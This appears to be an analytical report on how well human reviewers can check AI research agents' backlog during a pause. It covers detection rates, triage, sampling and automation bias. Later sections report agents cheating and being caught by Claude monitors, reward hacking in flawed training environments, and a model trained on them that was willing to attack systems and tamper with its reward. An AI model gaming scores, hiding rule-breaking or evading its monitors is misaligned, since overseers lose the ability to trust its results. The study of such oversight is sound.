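Extra review time is useful only if reviewers find more errors with it. The best measurements come from people checking other people's work in patents, software, medical journals and mathematics. AI agents make some mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers of agent research may do worse than these measurements suggest.

### How time and ability combine

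A simple formula separates a shortage of time from an inability to follow the work. It is an illustration with invented values and does not come from any of the studies below. Suppose a reviewer who spends *t* days on a flawed result finds the flaw with probability

*d*(*t*) = *D* × (1 − exp(−*t*/*T*))

Here *D* is the detection rate the reviewer would reach with unlimited time, and *T* is the number of days the reviewer takes to reach about 63% of *D*. The table sets *T* to three days and compares a reviewer who can follow most of the work with one who can't.

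| Days spent on each result | Detection rate if the ceiling is 90% | Detection rate if the ceiling is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 3 | 57% | 19% |
| 6 | 78% | 26% |
| 12 | 88% | 29% |
| 30 | 90% | 30% |

Increasing review time from one day to six roughly triples the detection rate in both columns, but the second reviewer still misses most flawed results. Out of 100 flawed results, the first reviewer misses 22 instead of 74, while the second misses 74 instead of 91 and would still miss 70 after spending a month on each.

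Pausing production gives reviewers more time per result (*t*). Only training, better explanations or better tools raise the reviewer's ceiling (*D*), though these also take time. The formula multiplies the two, so an increase in either makes the other more valuable. Doubling the second reviewer's ceiling from 30% to 60% adds 9 percentage points to the detection rate at one day per result and 26 points at six days.

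At six days each, the 53 items from Purdue would take one reviewer 318 working days, twice Gusev and Bernal Neira's estimate, which assumed three days each. Even for the more able reviewer, the second three days add only 21 points, compared with 57 for the first three.

### Patent examiners who got less time

The strongest evidence that time matters comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners spend about 19 hours on an application on average, and the office sets the expected hours by technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the expected hours by roughly 10 to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to measure what happens when the same examiner has less time for the same kind of work. Their data cover about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications decided between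 2002 and 2012.

The results are easy to interpret because patent law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless they find a reason to refuse it. An examiner who overlooks a flaw therefore tends to grant the patent, just as a reviewer who overlooks a flaw in agent research tends to approve the research.

| Pay grade | Hours for an application in artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in points | Same rise after allowing for years of experience |
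|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners who had about half as much time per application granted 10 to 19 percentage points more of their applications. That is a large change, since examiners turned down only about a third of applications overall. The time figures come from one of the most complex fields, while the grant rates cover all fields.

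Patent examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner must combine several earlier sources. Hurried reviewers of agent research might similarly skip the literature search that shows whether a result is new.

Inventors who won US patents from examiners with less time were less likely to also win protection in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards and spend more on each application, so the extra US patents were probably of lower quality, rather than good patents that junior examiners would have been too strict to grant.

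Promotions to the top two steps also give examiners authority to sign off on work without a senior colleague, which might itself raise the grant rate. But the rate rises at the lower steps too, where that authority doesn't change, and supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technology group. Frakes and Wasserman make a convincing case that these examiners were short of time. They measured the harm from cutting hours, though, and examiners who already had 45 hours might gain much less from another 45.

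### How fast people read code

Studies of software inspection support the same conclusion, though their evidence is weaker. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarizes two older sets of measurements. In one, inspectors who read 750 lines of code an hour found errors in 0.8% of the lines, while those who read 150 lines an hour found errors in 3.7%. Spending five times as long on each line uncovered 4.6 times as many errors, so the benefit of extra time barely diminished over this range.

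In the other set, the gains shrank as inspectors slowed down. Slowing from 200 lines an hour to 150 raised the errors found from 0.6% of lines to 1.2%, but slowing further to 50 lines an hour raised them only to 1.6%. In both sets, inspectors may have read simple code faster, and simple code probably contains fewer errors, so speed may not explain all of the difference.

In the first set, reading slowly uncovered more of the errors in a given piece of code but no more errors per hour of work. Those inspectors found about 5.6 errors an hour when they read 150 lines an hour, about 6.8 at 450 lines, and about 6 at 750. A pause that lets people read a whole backlog slowly will therefore help them find more errors in it. If the backlog is too large to read in full, slow reading gives the company fewer reviewed results, but it can trust those results more.

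At one organization described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers who reviewed their own code at more than 700 lines an hour found 14% of its defects. Colleagues who then inspected the code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68% of the remaining defects. By the formula above, the slower pace can explain only part of the difference, because spending about 3.5 times as long on each line can raise the detection rate at most 3.5 times, to 49%. The rest presumably came from having the code checked by a second person who didn't share the developer's assumptions.

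Reviewers also lose concentration when they read for long periods, so inspection guidelines usually limit a session to about two hours. Inspectors in one report found 72% more errors when they received the code in smaller pieces. A company that pauses for a month and asks its reviewers to read for eight hours a day will get fewer useful hours of review than it schedules.

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

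Journal reviewers are a closer match to people who check research, and experimenters have tested them by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues ran the most informative trial, with reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, and reported it in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They took three published papers about randomized trials, disguised them, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent every participant the three papers one at a time over most of a year.

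In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analyzed the results for 607 reviewers. Before any training, the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. In a similar 1998 experiment, described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into one paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

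The *BMJ* reviewers had three weeks for each paper but spent only about two hours on it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such experiments, reports averages of 117 minutes for reviewers with training and 109 for those without. The reviewers were unpaid, and most presumably had other work to do. To get reviewers to spend longer on each result, a company that pauses its agents would also have to free the reviewers from other duties and tell them how much time to spend.

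A detection rate of 29% after two hours is consistent with either kind of limit. If the reviewers could eventually have found every error, the formula implies that an eight-hour day would have raised their detection rate to about 74%. If their ceiling was 30%, six more hours would have found almost nothing. Schroter and her colleagues didn't vary the time, so we can't tell from their trial which limit applied. Researchers could find out by paying some reviewers to spend a day on each paper, and a company could run the same test on its own reviewers before deciding to pause.

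Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a standard fault in a trial's design that their training would have taught them to look for. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. This suggests that the limit on what reviewers catch depends on the kind of error, and that they do better when they have a list of known faults in mind.

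The reviewers may also have been better at finding errors than their scores indicate. Some probably stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper, and the topics were outside their usual expertise. Others may have tried less hard because they knew they were in an experiment, although knowing that someone would check their work could also have made them try harder.

Journals can tolerate reviewers catching only a small share of errors partly because authors are supposed to check their papers before anyone else sees them. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that this first check is missing when a researcher's agents produce more than the researcher can read. The reviewer is then the first person to examine the work and is likely to have more flaws to find.

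### Whether training raises the ceiling

After the first paper, one group in the *BMJ* trial attended a day-long workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, and a third got no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96, and the untrained group 2.13. The trained reviewers did not take significantly longer, so they must have used their two hours more effectively.

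A day's training produced a useful improvement of 40 to 50%, but even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, about six months after the second, the untrained group's average had risen to 2.71 errors found, while the trained groups averaged 3.37 and 3.18. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' first scores. Training had more effect on the verdicts. On the third paper, 91% of the home-study group recommended rejection, against 74% of the untrained group. All three papers deserved to be rejected, so these figures can't show whether training also made reviewers reject more sound work.

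Later research has added little. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a Cochrane review of ten randomized trials published up to April 2022, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has little confidence in most of the studies. On finding errors, it relies on a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which those with training found 3.25 of nine errors on average and those without found 2.7. These figures match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they probably come from that trial.

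It is also hard to pick good reviewers by their qualifications. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at a specialty journal with the ratings editors gave to 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the qualifications one might expect to matter, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict higher ratings. But when rating a review, editors may not have known which errors the reviewer had missed.

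Longer training may still improve reviews. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. They suggest journals might try something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study. The observational finding is hard to reconcile with Callaham and Tercier's, and people who choose a year of statistics may differ in other ways from those who don't.

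### When plenty of time was not enough

Skilled people working outside their field can do poorly on difficult questions even with ample time and internet access. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were working toward a doctorate in the relevant subject answered 65% of the questions correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

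Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The questions were written to be hard for outsiders, which exaggerates the gap, and half an hour is far less than a reviewer would get in a pause. But the outsiders were able researchers in their own fields, and a second half hour seems very unlikely to have made up for the experts' years of study.

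Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998. It combined a long written argument with a large number of computer calculations, and the journal recruited twelve specialist referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations, and that they had no energy left to continue. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

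The referees could follow the argument well enough to be nearly sure of it, but they couldn't check the calculations by hand, and another four years would probably have made little difference. Hales instead started a project to turn the whole proof into a form a computer could check, and his team finished in 2014. The check settled the question, but it took longer than the refereeing had.

Formalizing some proofs is now much faster. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, formalizing and checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean took 17 hours, although mathematicians still have to check that the Lean statement matches the claim. A team with a backlog of proofs might therefore gain more from formalizing them than from months of extra reading, but the agents would have to keep running to do the formalizing.

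Tools also work better when people use their time to make an argument easier to follow. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The model had written about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Mathematicians read the argument and condensed it, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and the proof was then checked in Lean. Condensing the proof gave experts something they could work on, since nobody could have refereed 31 million tokens in a few weeks.

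### Why reviewers stop looking

So far, *t* has meant the time a reviewer spends on a result. A pause makes more time available, but reviewers may not use it, because people check less carefully when an automated system has usually been right.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists first documented it in aviation and monitoring tasks, with systems far simpler than today's AI. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report and followed its advice when it was wrong.

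The effect also appears with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. Labeling data is much simpler than reviewing research, and the strength of the bias varies with the task, the software people use and whether they are accountable for the outcome. But research review takes a lot of effort. Even during a pause, a reviewer who doubts a result may have to rerun an experiment instead of approving the result and moving on.

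Lermen expects the problem to be worse for AI research because reviewers can't easily spot-check it. It may also be worse because reviewers who understand less find fewer mistakes, which gives them more reason to think the agents are reliable. Suppose 5% of results are flawed and a reviewer with a ceiling of 90% spends six days on each result. That reviewer finds a flaw in about one result in 26 and has a 45% chance of finding nothing wrong in the first 20. If the ceiling is 30% instead, the reviewer finds a flaw in about one result in 77, and the chance of finding nothing wrong in the first 20 rises to 77%.

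People can also become too suspicious. Dietvorst and colleagues, whom *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* also cites, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. A reviewer who catches one bad error early might reject sound work for weeks. Rejecting sound work would be safer than approving everything, but it would lengthen the queue.

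A pause probably helps with some of this, since reviewers who are not in a hurry have time to follow up on doubts. It doesn't relieve the boredom of reading result after result that seems fine, and a long pause may make that boredom worse. A company could counter the boredom by slipping known errors into the queue, much as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for testing review methods, and could check whether reviewers' detection rate fell over time.

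### How long it takes to learn the work

A pause could also raise *D*, because reviewers could use the time to learn the work. The GPQA experts were once outsiders too, and became experts through years of study.

How long the pause must be for this to matter depends on how quickly people learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reviewer has 20 results to check and a ceiling of 30%. Each working day of study raises the ceiling by half a percentage point, up to a maximum of 90% after 120 days. *T* is still three days. The reviewer can spend the whole pause checking results, or study for the first half and check results in the second.

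| Length of pause in working days | Detection rate if all the time goes to checking | Detection rate if half goes to study |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 8% |
| 60 | 19% | 18% |
| 120 | 26% | 38% |
| 240 | 29% | 78% |

In a six-week pause, study is a mistake because it takes time away from checking before the reviewer has learned much. A plan that includes study breaks even with one that only checks results at about 68 working days, a little over three months. In a pause of nearly a year, study helps a great deal, while a reviewer who only checks results gains almost nothing from the second half of the year. If reviewers learned half as fast, the break-even point would be about 102 working days, or nearly five months.

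The learning rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Assuming that the ceiling triples in six months is optimistic, because a day's training in the *BMJ* trial had a modest effect that faded, and a doctorate takes years. But reviewers at an AI company would start with much more relevant knowledge than the outsiders who attempted GPQA, and might only need to learn one new method, which could take a few weeks.

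A pause of a few weeks is therefore best spent on results that reviewers can already follow. Reviewers would need at least several months to learn to follow the rest, and the company would have to assign some of them to study from the start instead of clearing the queue. They could also study while the agents keep working, which would cost the company less, but the methods could keep changing as they learned. If new models bring new methods every few months, a reviewer who needs six months to learn one set may never catch up without a pause. A pause at one company only partly solves this, because its reviewers will fall behind again if it later adopts methods that its rivals developed in the meantime.

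## What triage and selective deep review can catch during a pause

In a pause of a few weeks, reviewers can read only part of a large backlog. Five reviewers spending three working days on each result would take six weeks to review 50. If 1,000 results are waiting, 950 would remain unread, and what the reviewers can infer about those depends on how they chose the 50.

### A procedure for sorting

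A company that used a pause only for sorting and partial review could proceed like this:

1. Group results that share a method, a dataset or a piece of code.
2. Set aside duplicates and results that were already known.
3. Rank the rest by how much harm an error would do and by how much later work depends on the result.
4. Review the top group in depth, together with a random sample of everything else.
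5. Keep all unread results out of use.

Grouping similar methods saves reviewers a lot of reading when agents work alike. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that would correct ten known failures in small language models. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A reviewer who understands one method in such a group only needs to read how the others differ.

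The agents also had to describe each method in a short, fixed-format paper before they saw any score. These papers were meant to let a person understand what the agents had tried, because there were far too many methods for anyone to rerun. At six minutes per paper, one person could sort all 1,601 into groups in 20 working days. As with the ten papers on scheming, though, a hundred near-identical successes would be weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

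Reviewers can save even more time by first checking what many results depend on. At Purdue, 269 certified bounds relied on one faulty verifying program. An expert who read that program first would have learned more than one who checked dozens of bounds. Suppose 1,000 results rest on ten pieces of evaluation code, about a hundred on each. The five reviewers could spend 15 working days on each piece, and if they found a flaw in one, they would know to distrust about a hundred results at once. To do this, the company needs to know what each result uses. That is fairly easy to record for code and data, but there may be no record of which earlier finding gave an agent its idea.

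The hold on unread results provides most of the protection, because an error in a result that nobody uses does no harm, even if no one finds it. But a strict hold leaves 95% of the agents' output idle, so managers will want to release it if the reviewed sample looks clean.

### What a random sample can catch

Suppose *N* results are waiting, *F* of them are flawed, and reviewers read *n* results at random with a detection rate of *d*. Any given flawed result has an *n*/*N* chance of being in the sample, and a reviewer who reads it notices the flaw with probability *d*. The chance of catching at least one flaw is then very nearly

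1 − (1 − *d* × *n*/*N*)^*F*

The table applies this to 50 results read at random out of 1,000.

| Flawed results among the 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one with perfect detection | Same chance at a detection rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% |

A detection rate of 30% is realistic for hurried readers, since the *BMJ* reviewers found 29% of the planted major errors before they had any training.

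Random sampling works well against common faults. If a tenth of 1,000 results share a bug, a careful review of 50 will almost certainly find it, and reviewers can then search the other 950 for the same bug. But a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including a single decisive error, such as a mistake in the one honesty test that a company relies on when it deploys a model. To have a 95% chance of catching that error, reviewers who notice every flaw would have to read 950 of the results. Reviewers who notice only 30% of flaws would have a 30% chance of catching it even if they read all 1,000.

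Managers can easily read too much into a clean sample. If a share *p* of the results is flawed and a review has probability *d* of catching the flaw in a flawed result, the chance that *n* reviews find nothing wrong is (1 − *d* × *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the flaw rate. The figures below are slightly conservative because they ignore the backlog's limited size.

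| Reviews that found nothing wrong | Highest plausible flaw rate with perfect detection | Same limit at a detection rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 86% |
| 50 | 6% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 5% |

If reviewers catch 30% of the flawed results they read and find none in a sample of 50, roughly 180 of the 950 unread results could still be flawed. If a backlog contained 20 flawed results, a company that released the unread ones whenever 50 reviews found no flaws would do so 74% of the time with these reviewers and 36% of the time with perfect ones. The company can't tell which figure is closer to its own risk unless it measures its reviewers' detection rate, for instance by planting known errors in the sample.

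If reviewers find one flawed result among the 50, the flaw rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, so the count alone is of little use. The kind of flaw is more informative, because a typing error in one script affects only one result, while a leak of test data into training gives reviewers reason to look for the same leak everywhere.

Reviewers also have to decide how deeply to read the random sample. Suppose they have 150 working days. By the detection formula used earlier, with a ceiling of 90%, they would have a 3.8% chance of catching any given flaw if they read 150 results for one day each, 2.8% with 50 results at three days each, and 1.9% with 25 results at six days each. Quick reading does best because the formula treats the first hours on a result as the most productive. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption in a model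 of journal review, though it allows that returns may rise at first. If reviewers need a day to get into a result before they can find anything, one-day reviews catch nothing, and three days per result (2.2%) is better than six (1.8%). So reviewers of the random sample should read far enough to understand each result and then move on, and extra weeks are better spent on the top group.

### When ranking beats random choice

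A random sample of 50 results from 1,000 has a 5% chance of including any particular one. Ranking the results and reviewing the top 50 is better if the results that matter most have more than a 5% chance of being in that group. The advantage can be very large when the error is in a result that a decision will rest on, because a company often knows which results those are. If reviewers are certain to read that result, their chance of catching the error equals their detection rate. Even a 30% detection rate makes them twenty times as likely to catch it as they would be with a random sample, where the chance is 1.5%. They can raise the detection rate by spending more time on the result.

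Stakes and dependence are good criteria for ranking because they come from the company's own plans and records, and an agent's write-up can't change them much. Apparent quality is a weaker criterion because even experts disagree about it. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that in both experiments, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

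High scores can mislead too, because the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upward, as Chen and colleagues point out. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average. The top of a leaderboard is therefore a good place to look for exaggerated results. Chen and colleagues gave their leading methods fresh tests, including a benchmark the agents had never seen, and for all ten failures the top method still beat the untrained model. This form of selective deep review takes little human effort, because a computer retests a handful of results that people might use.

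Reviewers can learn little about the rest of the backlog from the top group, because they chose it for being different. A ranking can also be worse than random choice at finding errors. If agents had learned that bold claims attract scrutiny, for example, errors might be more common among the modest results that rank low, and reviewers would find out only by sampling those results. The random sample also has to be large enough. If reviewers spend 40 of their 50 readings on the top group and choose the other ten at random from the rest, those ten can't rule out a flaw rate of 26% among the rest, even if reviewers find no flaws in them and miss nothing.

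### Why cheap production makes sorting harder

People who sort a backlog may judge research partly by how ambitious its scope is, as journal editors do in Achim's model, because weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate.

In the model, the editor announces how deeply reviewers will check work of each scope, and researchers then choose a scope. They want deep review because they value the contribution that review establishes.

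Even the best possible rule wastes some of the reviewers' time. If strong work received all the scrutiny it deserved, weaker researchers would have an incentive to imitate strong work. The editor therefore gives strong work somewhat less scrutiny, and weak work somewhat more, than would be ideal if the editor could see quality directly.

As research becomes easier to produce, weak work can more easily imitate strong work. The editor can demand broader work from anyone who wants the treatment reserved for strong research, but reviewers then have more to check. Achim proves that holding the temptation to imitate at a fixed level eventually uses up any finite supply of reviewer time. The editor then has to treat strong and weak work more alike.

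Ambitious write-ups become a less useful guide for triage if agents can produce them for unimportant results. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of results are important, and 80% of the important results and 10% of the unimportant ones have ambitious write-ups. If reviewers read only results with ambitious write-ups, 47% of what they read is important. If agents can produce such write-ups for 70% of the unimportant results, that share falls to 11%, barely above the 10% reviewers would get by picking at random.

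Some evidence suggests that this is happening. Achim cites a study of manuscripts in which more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication when people had written the text themselves, but a lower chance when a language model had helped. An editor could start treating polish as a warning sign, but this would probably work only until authors noticed.

A company can have the same problem. During a hold on use, results can't be used until they are reviewed, so a team that wants to use its agents' results has a reason to make them look important. If the first pause comes without warning, nobody will have adapted to the sorting rule, but by the second, teams may have learned which descriptions get a result to the front of the queue. Agents could learn the same thing if their training rewards results that pass review.

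Similar worries apply to sorting by software. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, argues that people can game any automated rule that steers reviewers' attention. She separates checks of basic integrity, such as a search for invented citations or missing code, from checks that claim to measure scientific quality, such as statistical significance or robustness to different analyses. Reviewers can reasonably send back a result that fails an integrity check, but poor science may still pass a quality check, and authors who know about the check will work to pass it. She doesn't want to ban such tools, but she wants their developers to state how they assume each measure relates to good research.

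In Achim's model, reviewers establish more knowledge if checking takes less time or if an initial screening reveals more about quality. Submission fees that rise with scope can also discourage imitation. A company that rations reviewer hours among its teams could similarly deduct more hours for a broad claim than for a narrow one.

### When sorting is worth the time

Time spent sorting the backlog leaves less time for reviewing it. In *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions*, Sun, Argon and Ziya (2017) work out when triage is worth the time in emergency medicine, where the same problem arises. In their model, a lone medic has to treat a group of patients, some more urgent than others. All the patients are there at the start and no more arrive, as with the backlog in a production pause. The medic can treat patients in random order or spend time finding out how urgent a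 patient is, which makes everyone else wait longer.

The best policy is to begin with triage when there are many patients and to skip it when there are few. Under the conditions that Sun and colleagues consider most realistic, the medic treats each urgent patient as soon as triage identifies one and leaves non-urgent patients until no urgent or unexamined patients remain. They warn that an overwhelmed medic may be tempted to skip triage to save time, which could be shortsighted.

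Suppose one result in ten in a research backlog is urgent, and each day of waiting does 20 times as much harm for an urgent result as for an ordinary one. Suppose also that reviewing a result takes three days and sorting it takes one. If one reviewer either sorts everything in this way or sorts nothing, sorting reduces the total harm from waiting once there are at least six results. With 100 results, it reduces that harm by about 14%, or by about 36% if sorting each result takes half a day. If sorting takes more than about 1.35 days per result, or 45% of the review time, it never reduces the harm, however long the queue. These figures depend on the invented values for harm, but they show that sorting has to be much quicker than reviewing.

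Once the reviewer knows what each item is, a standard scheduling rule gives the best order by putting first the item for which waiting does the most harm relative to the hours of review it needs. A result that could delay a safety decision and takes a day to check should therefore come before one with the same stakes that takes two weeks.

The medic in the model eventually treats everyone, but most results in a large backlog never get a careful reader. Sorting matters more for a backlog because it decides which results people read at all, but it can also use up the time for reading. Suppose five reviewers have 150 working days between them and each review takes three days. If they spend an hour sorting each of 1,000 results, sorting takes 125 days and leaves time for about eight reviews. Each of those eight results would have to be more than six times as likely as a randomly chosen one to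 include the important flaw for sorting to beat reviewing 50 at random. At six minutes per result, sorting takes 12.5 days and leaves time for about 45 reviews, so even a slightly informative ranking is worthwhile.

This is the best argument for having software do the first sort, provided the software is accurate enough. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), which uses content moderation as its example, adds up the costs of filtering, hiring reviewers, misclassifying items and making them wait. A company that measured only how fast its queue moved would leave out the cost of misclassification, which in a research backlog includes every serious error the software ranks near the bottom.

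Software can also influence the people who read what it selects. Bhargava and colleagues warn that reviewers who see an AI report first may anchor on it and make the same mistakes as the AI and each other. A company could reduce this risk by hiding the software's verdicts from the people who read the random sample. It could then compare their findings with the software's.

### How much people actually read

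Published projects use parts of this procedure. *MLReplicate* (2026) put 37 AI-written papers through three AI reviewers, and ten were accepted. Three people then reviewed each of the ten and were markedly more critical than the AI reviewers. Having people review only the accepted papers can reveal that AI reviewers let too much through, but not which papers they wrongly rejected.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to improve on published machine learning research. The system reported improvements on 86 of 107 problems and produced a paper on each. It revised its drafts with the help of an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, which accepted 91.9% of the finished papers. Another AI reviewer that played no part in the revisions accepted 72.1%.

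For 49 of the papers, Nam and colleagues show what happened in each round of revision.

| Stage | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the outside AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one round of review and new experiments | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| After two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round probably improved the papers, since both reviewers accepted many more of them. After the second round, only ScholarPeer accepted more. The drop in the last column is two papers and may be chance, but it gives no sign of a real improvement. Software that sorts a backlog should therefore also be a reviewer whose feedback the agents have never seen.

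According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, nine people scored 33 of the 86 papers, or 38%. If the 33 were chosen at random, a single flawed paper had a 38% chance of being among them. If reviewers detected flaws 30% of the time, the chance of catching the flaw was about 12%. With five flawed papers, the chance of catching at least one was over 90% with perfect detection and about 46% with 30% detection. If the papers were not chosen at random, the scores are weak evidence about the other 53. A reviewer asked for a score may also check less than one asked to find errors.

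Human reviewers need the logs and code as well as the papers. *FARS* (2026), a report on another automated research system, warns that AI papers can contain invented citations, results that nobody can verify and methods that differ from the code, and that current AI reviewers aren't designed to detect these problems. The system's developers therefore combined reviews by human experts with an audit of the files behind each paper. An audit of 50 ScientistTwo papers confirmed the reported scores in all 50, but found 11 in which the description of the method did not match the code. After another agent corrected the papers, the audit found no mismatches.

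In Anthropic's study of the ten alignment failures, Claude models did the monitoring. Before each training run, one monitor read the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the agent's short paper. After the run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the full record of the agent's work in chunks and rated how suspicious each chunk was from 1 to 5. Any rating of 4 or more flagged the record, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read all of it to confirm the cheating.

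Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 records (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. Chen and colleagues do not report that any person read the records. The monitors were looking for cheating, so a record that passed could still contain an honest mistake.

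The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. If they caught 30% of it, about 130 records contained cheating, and 91 of those are among the 1,562 that passed. Someone who read 50 of the 1,562 at random and recognized any cheating in them would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the monitors caught 90%, they missed only about four cases, and the same reader would have had about a 12% chance of finding one. Reading 50 records would therefore have helped considerably in judging whether the monitors were good or poor, provided the reader was good at spotting cheating. A reader who noticed only 30% of cases would have had about a 58% chance of finding one even if the monitors had missed 91.

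## What past pauses and intake limits achieved

No AI company appears to have published a case of stopping its research agents so that people could work through a backlog of results. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI stopped other kinds of work, mostly to repair security or to fix the tasks they train models on. Scientific archives and security programs also limited what they accepted, because they were receiving more submissions than people could handle. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers found more errors during these pauses and limits, but the cases give some idea of how long a stop lasts, how people use the time and whether the backlog returns.

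### The freeze on training environments

The closest precedent comes from Anthropic in April 2026. Reinforcement learning trains a model in environments, each of which sets a task and scores the model's attempt. If an environment is flawed, the model can learn to fool the scoring program instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by that spring the company was building environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and flaws began to arrive faster than staff could filter or fix them. Some training runs had also mistakenly used the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking.

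Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group of staff rebuilt the software behind the environments and wrote a specification that every environment must now meet. The environments' builders spent the month testing and repairing them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and each repaired environment had to pass review before it could be used in another training run. The freeze therefore paused the production of environments, rather than research, and also put their use on hold.

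During that month Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only once someone had fixed them. It is unclear how much the extra time contributed, because the specification and the review process also changed, and Anthropic gives neither an earlier flag rate nor the length of the queue before and after.

The freeze also gave Anthropic's staff time to test old environments, since they could no longer add new ones, so the clearance rate probably rose during the pause. The earlier calculations for Purdue used a fixed number of reviewers. If someone who had been running the agents joined the single reviewer once the agents stopped, the pause in that example would last about 70 working days instead of 139.

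Flawed environments still got through. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened before or after the freeze. Its remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, not to give reviewers more hours. That seems sensible, since the monitor had already flagged the problems for these reviewers. In a later post, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove bad environments.

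An Anthropic experiment also gives some idea of what such flaws can do. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack computer systems and tamper with its own reward to get a high score. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. But the experiment probably exaggerates what the freeze prevented, because the training was much more concentrated on flawed environments than it would be in a mix where most environments are sound. Anthropic only suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that happened.

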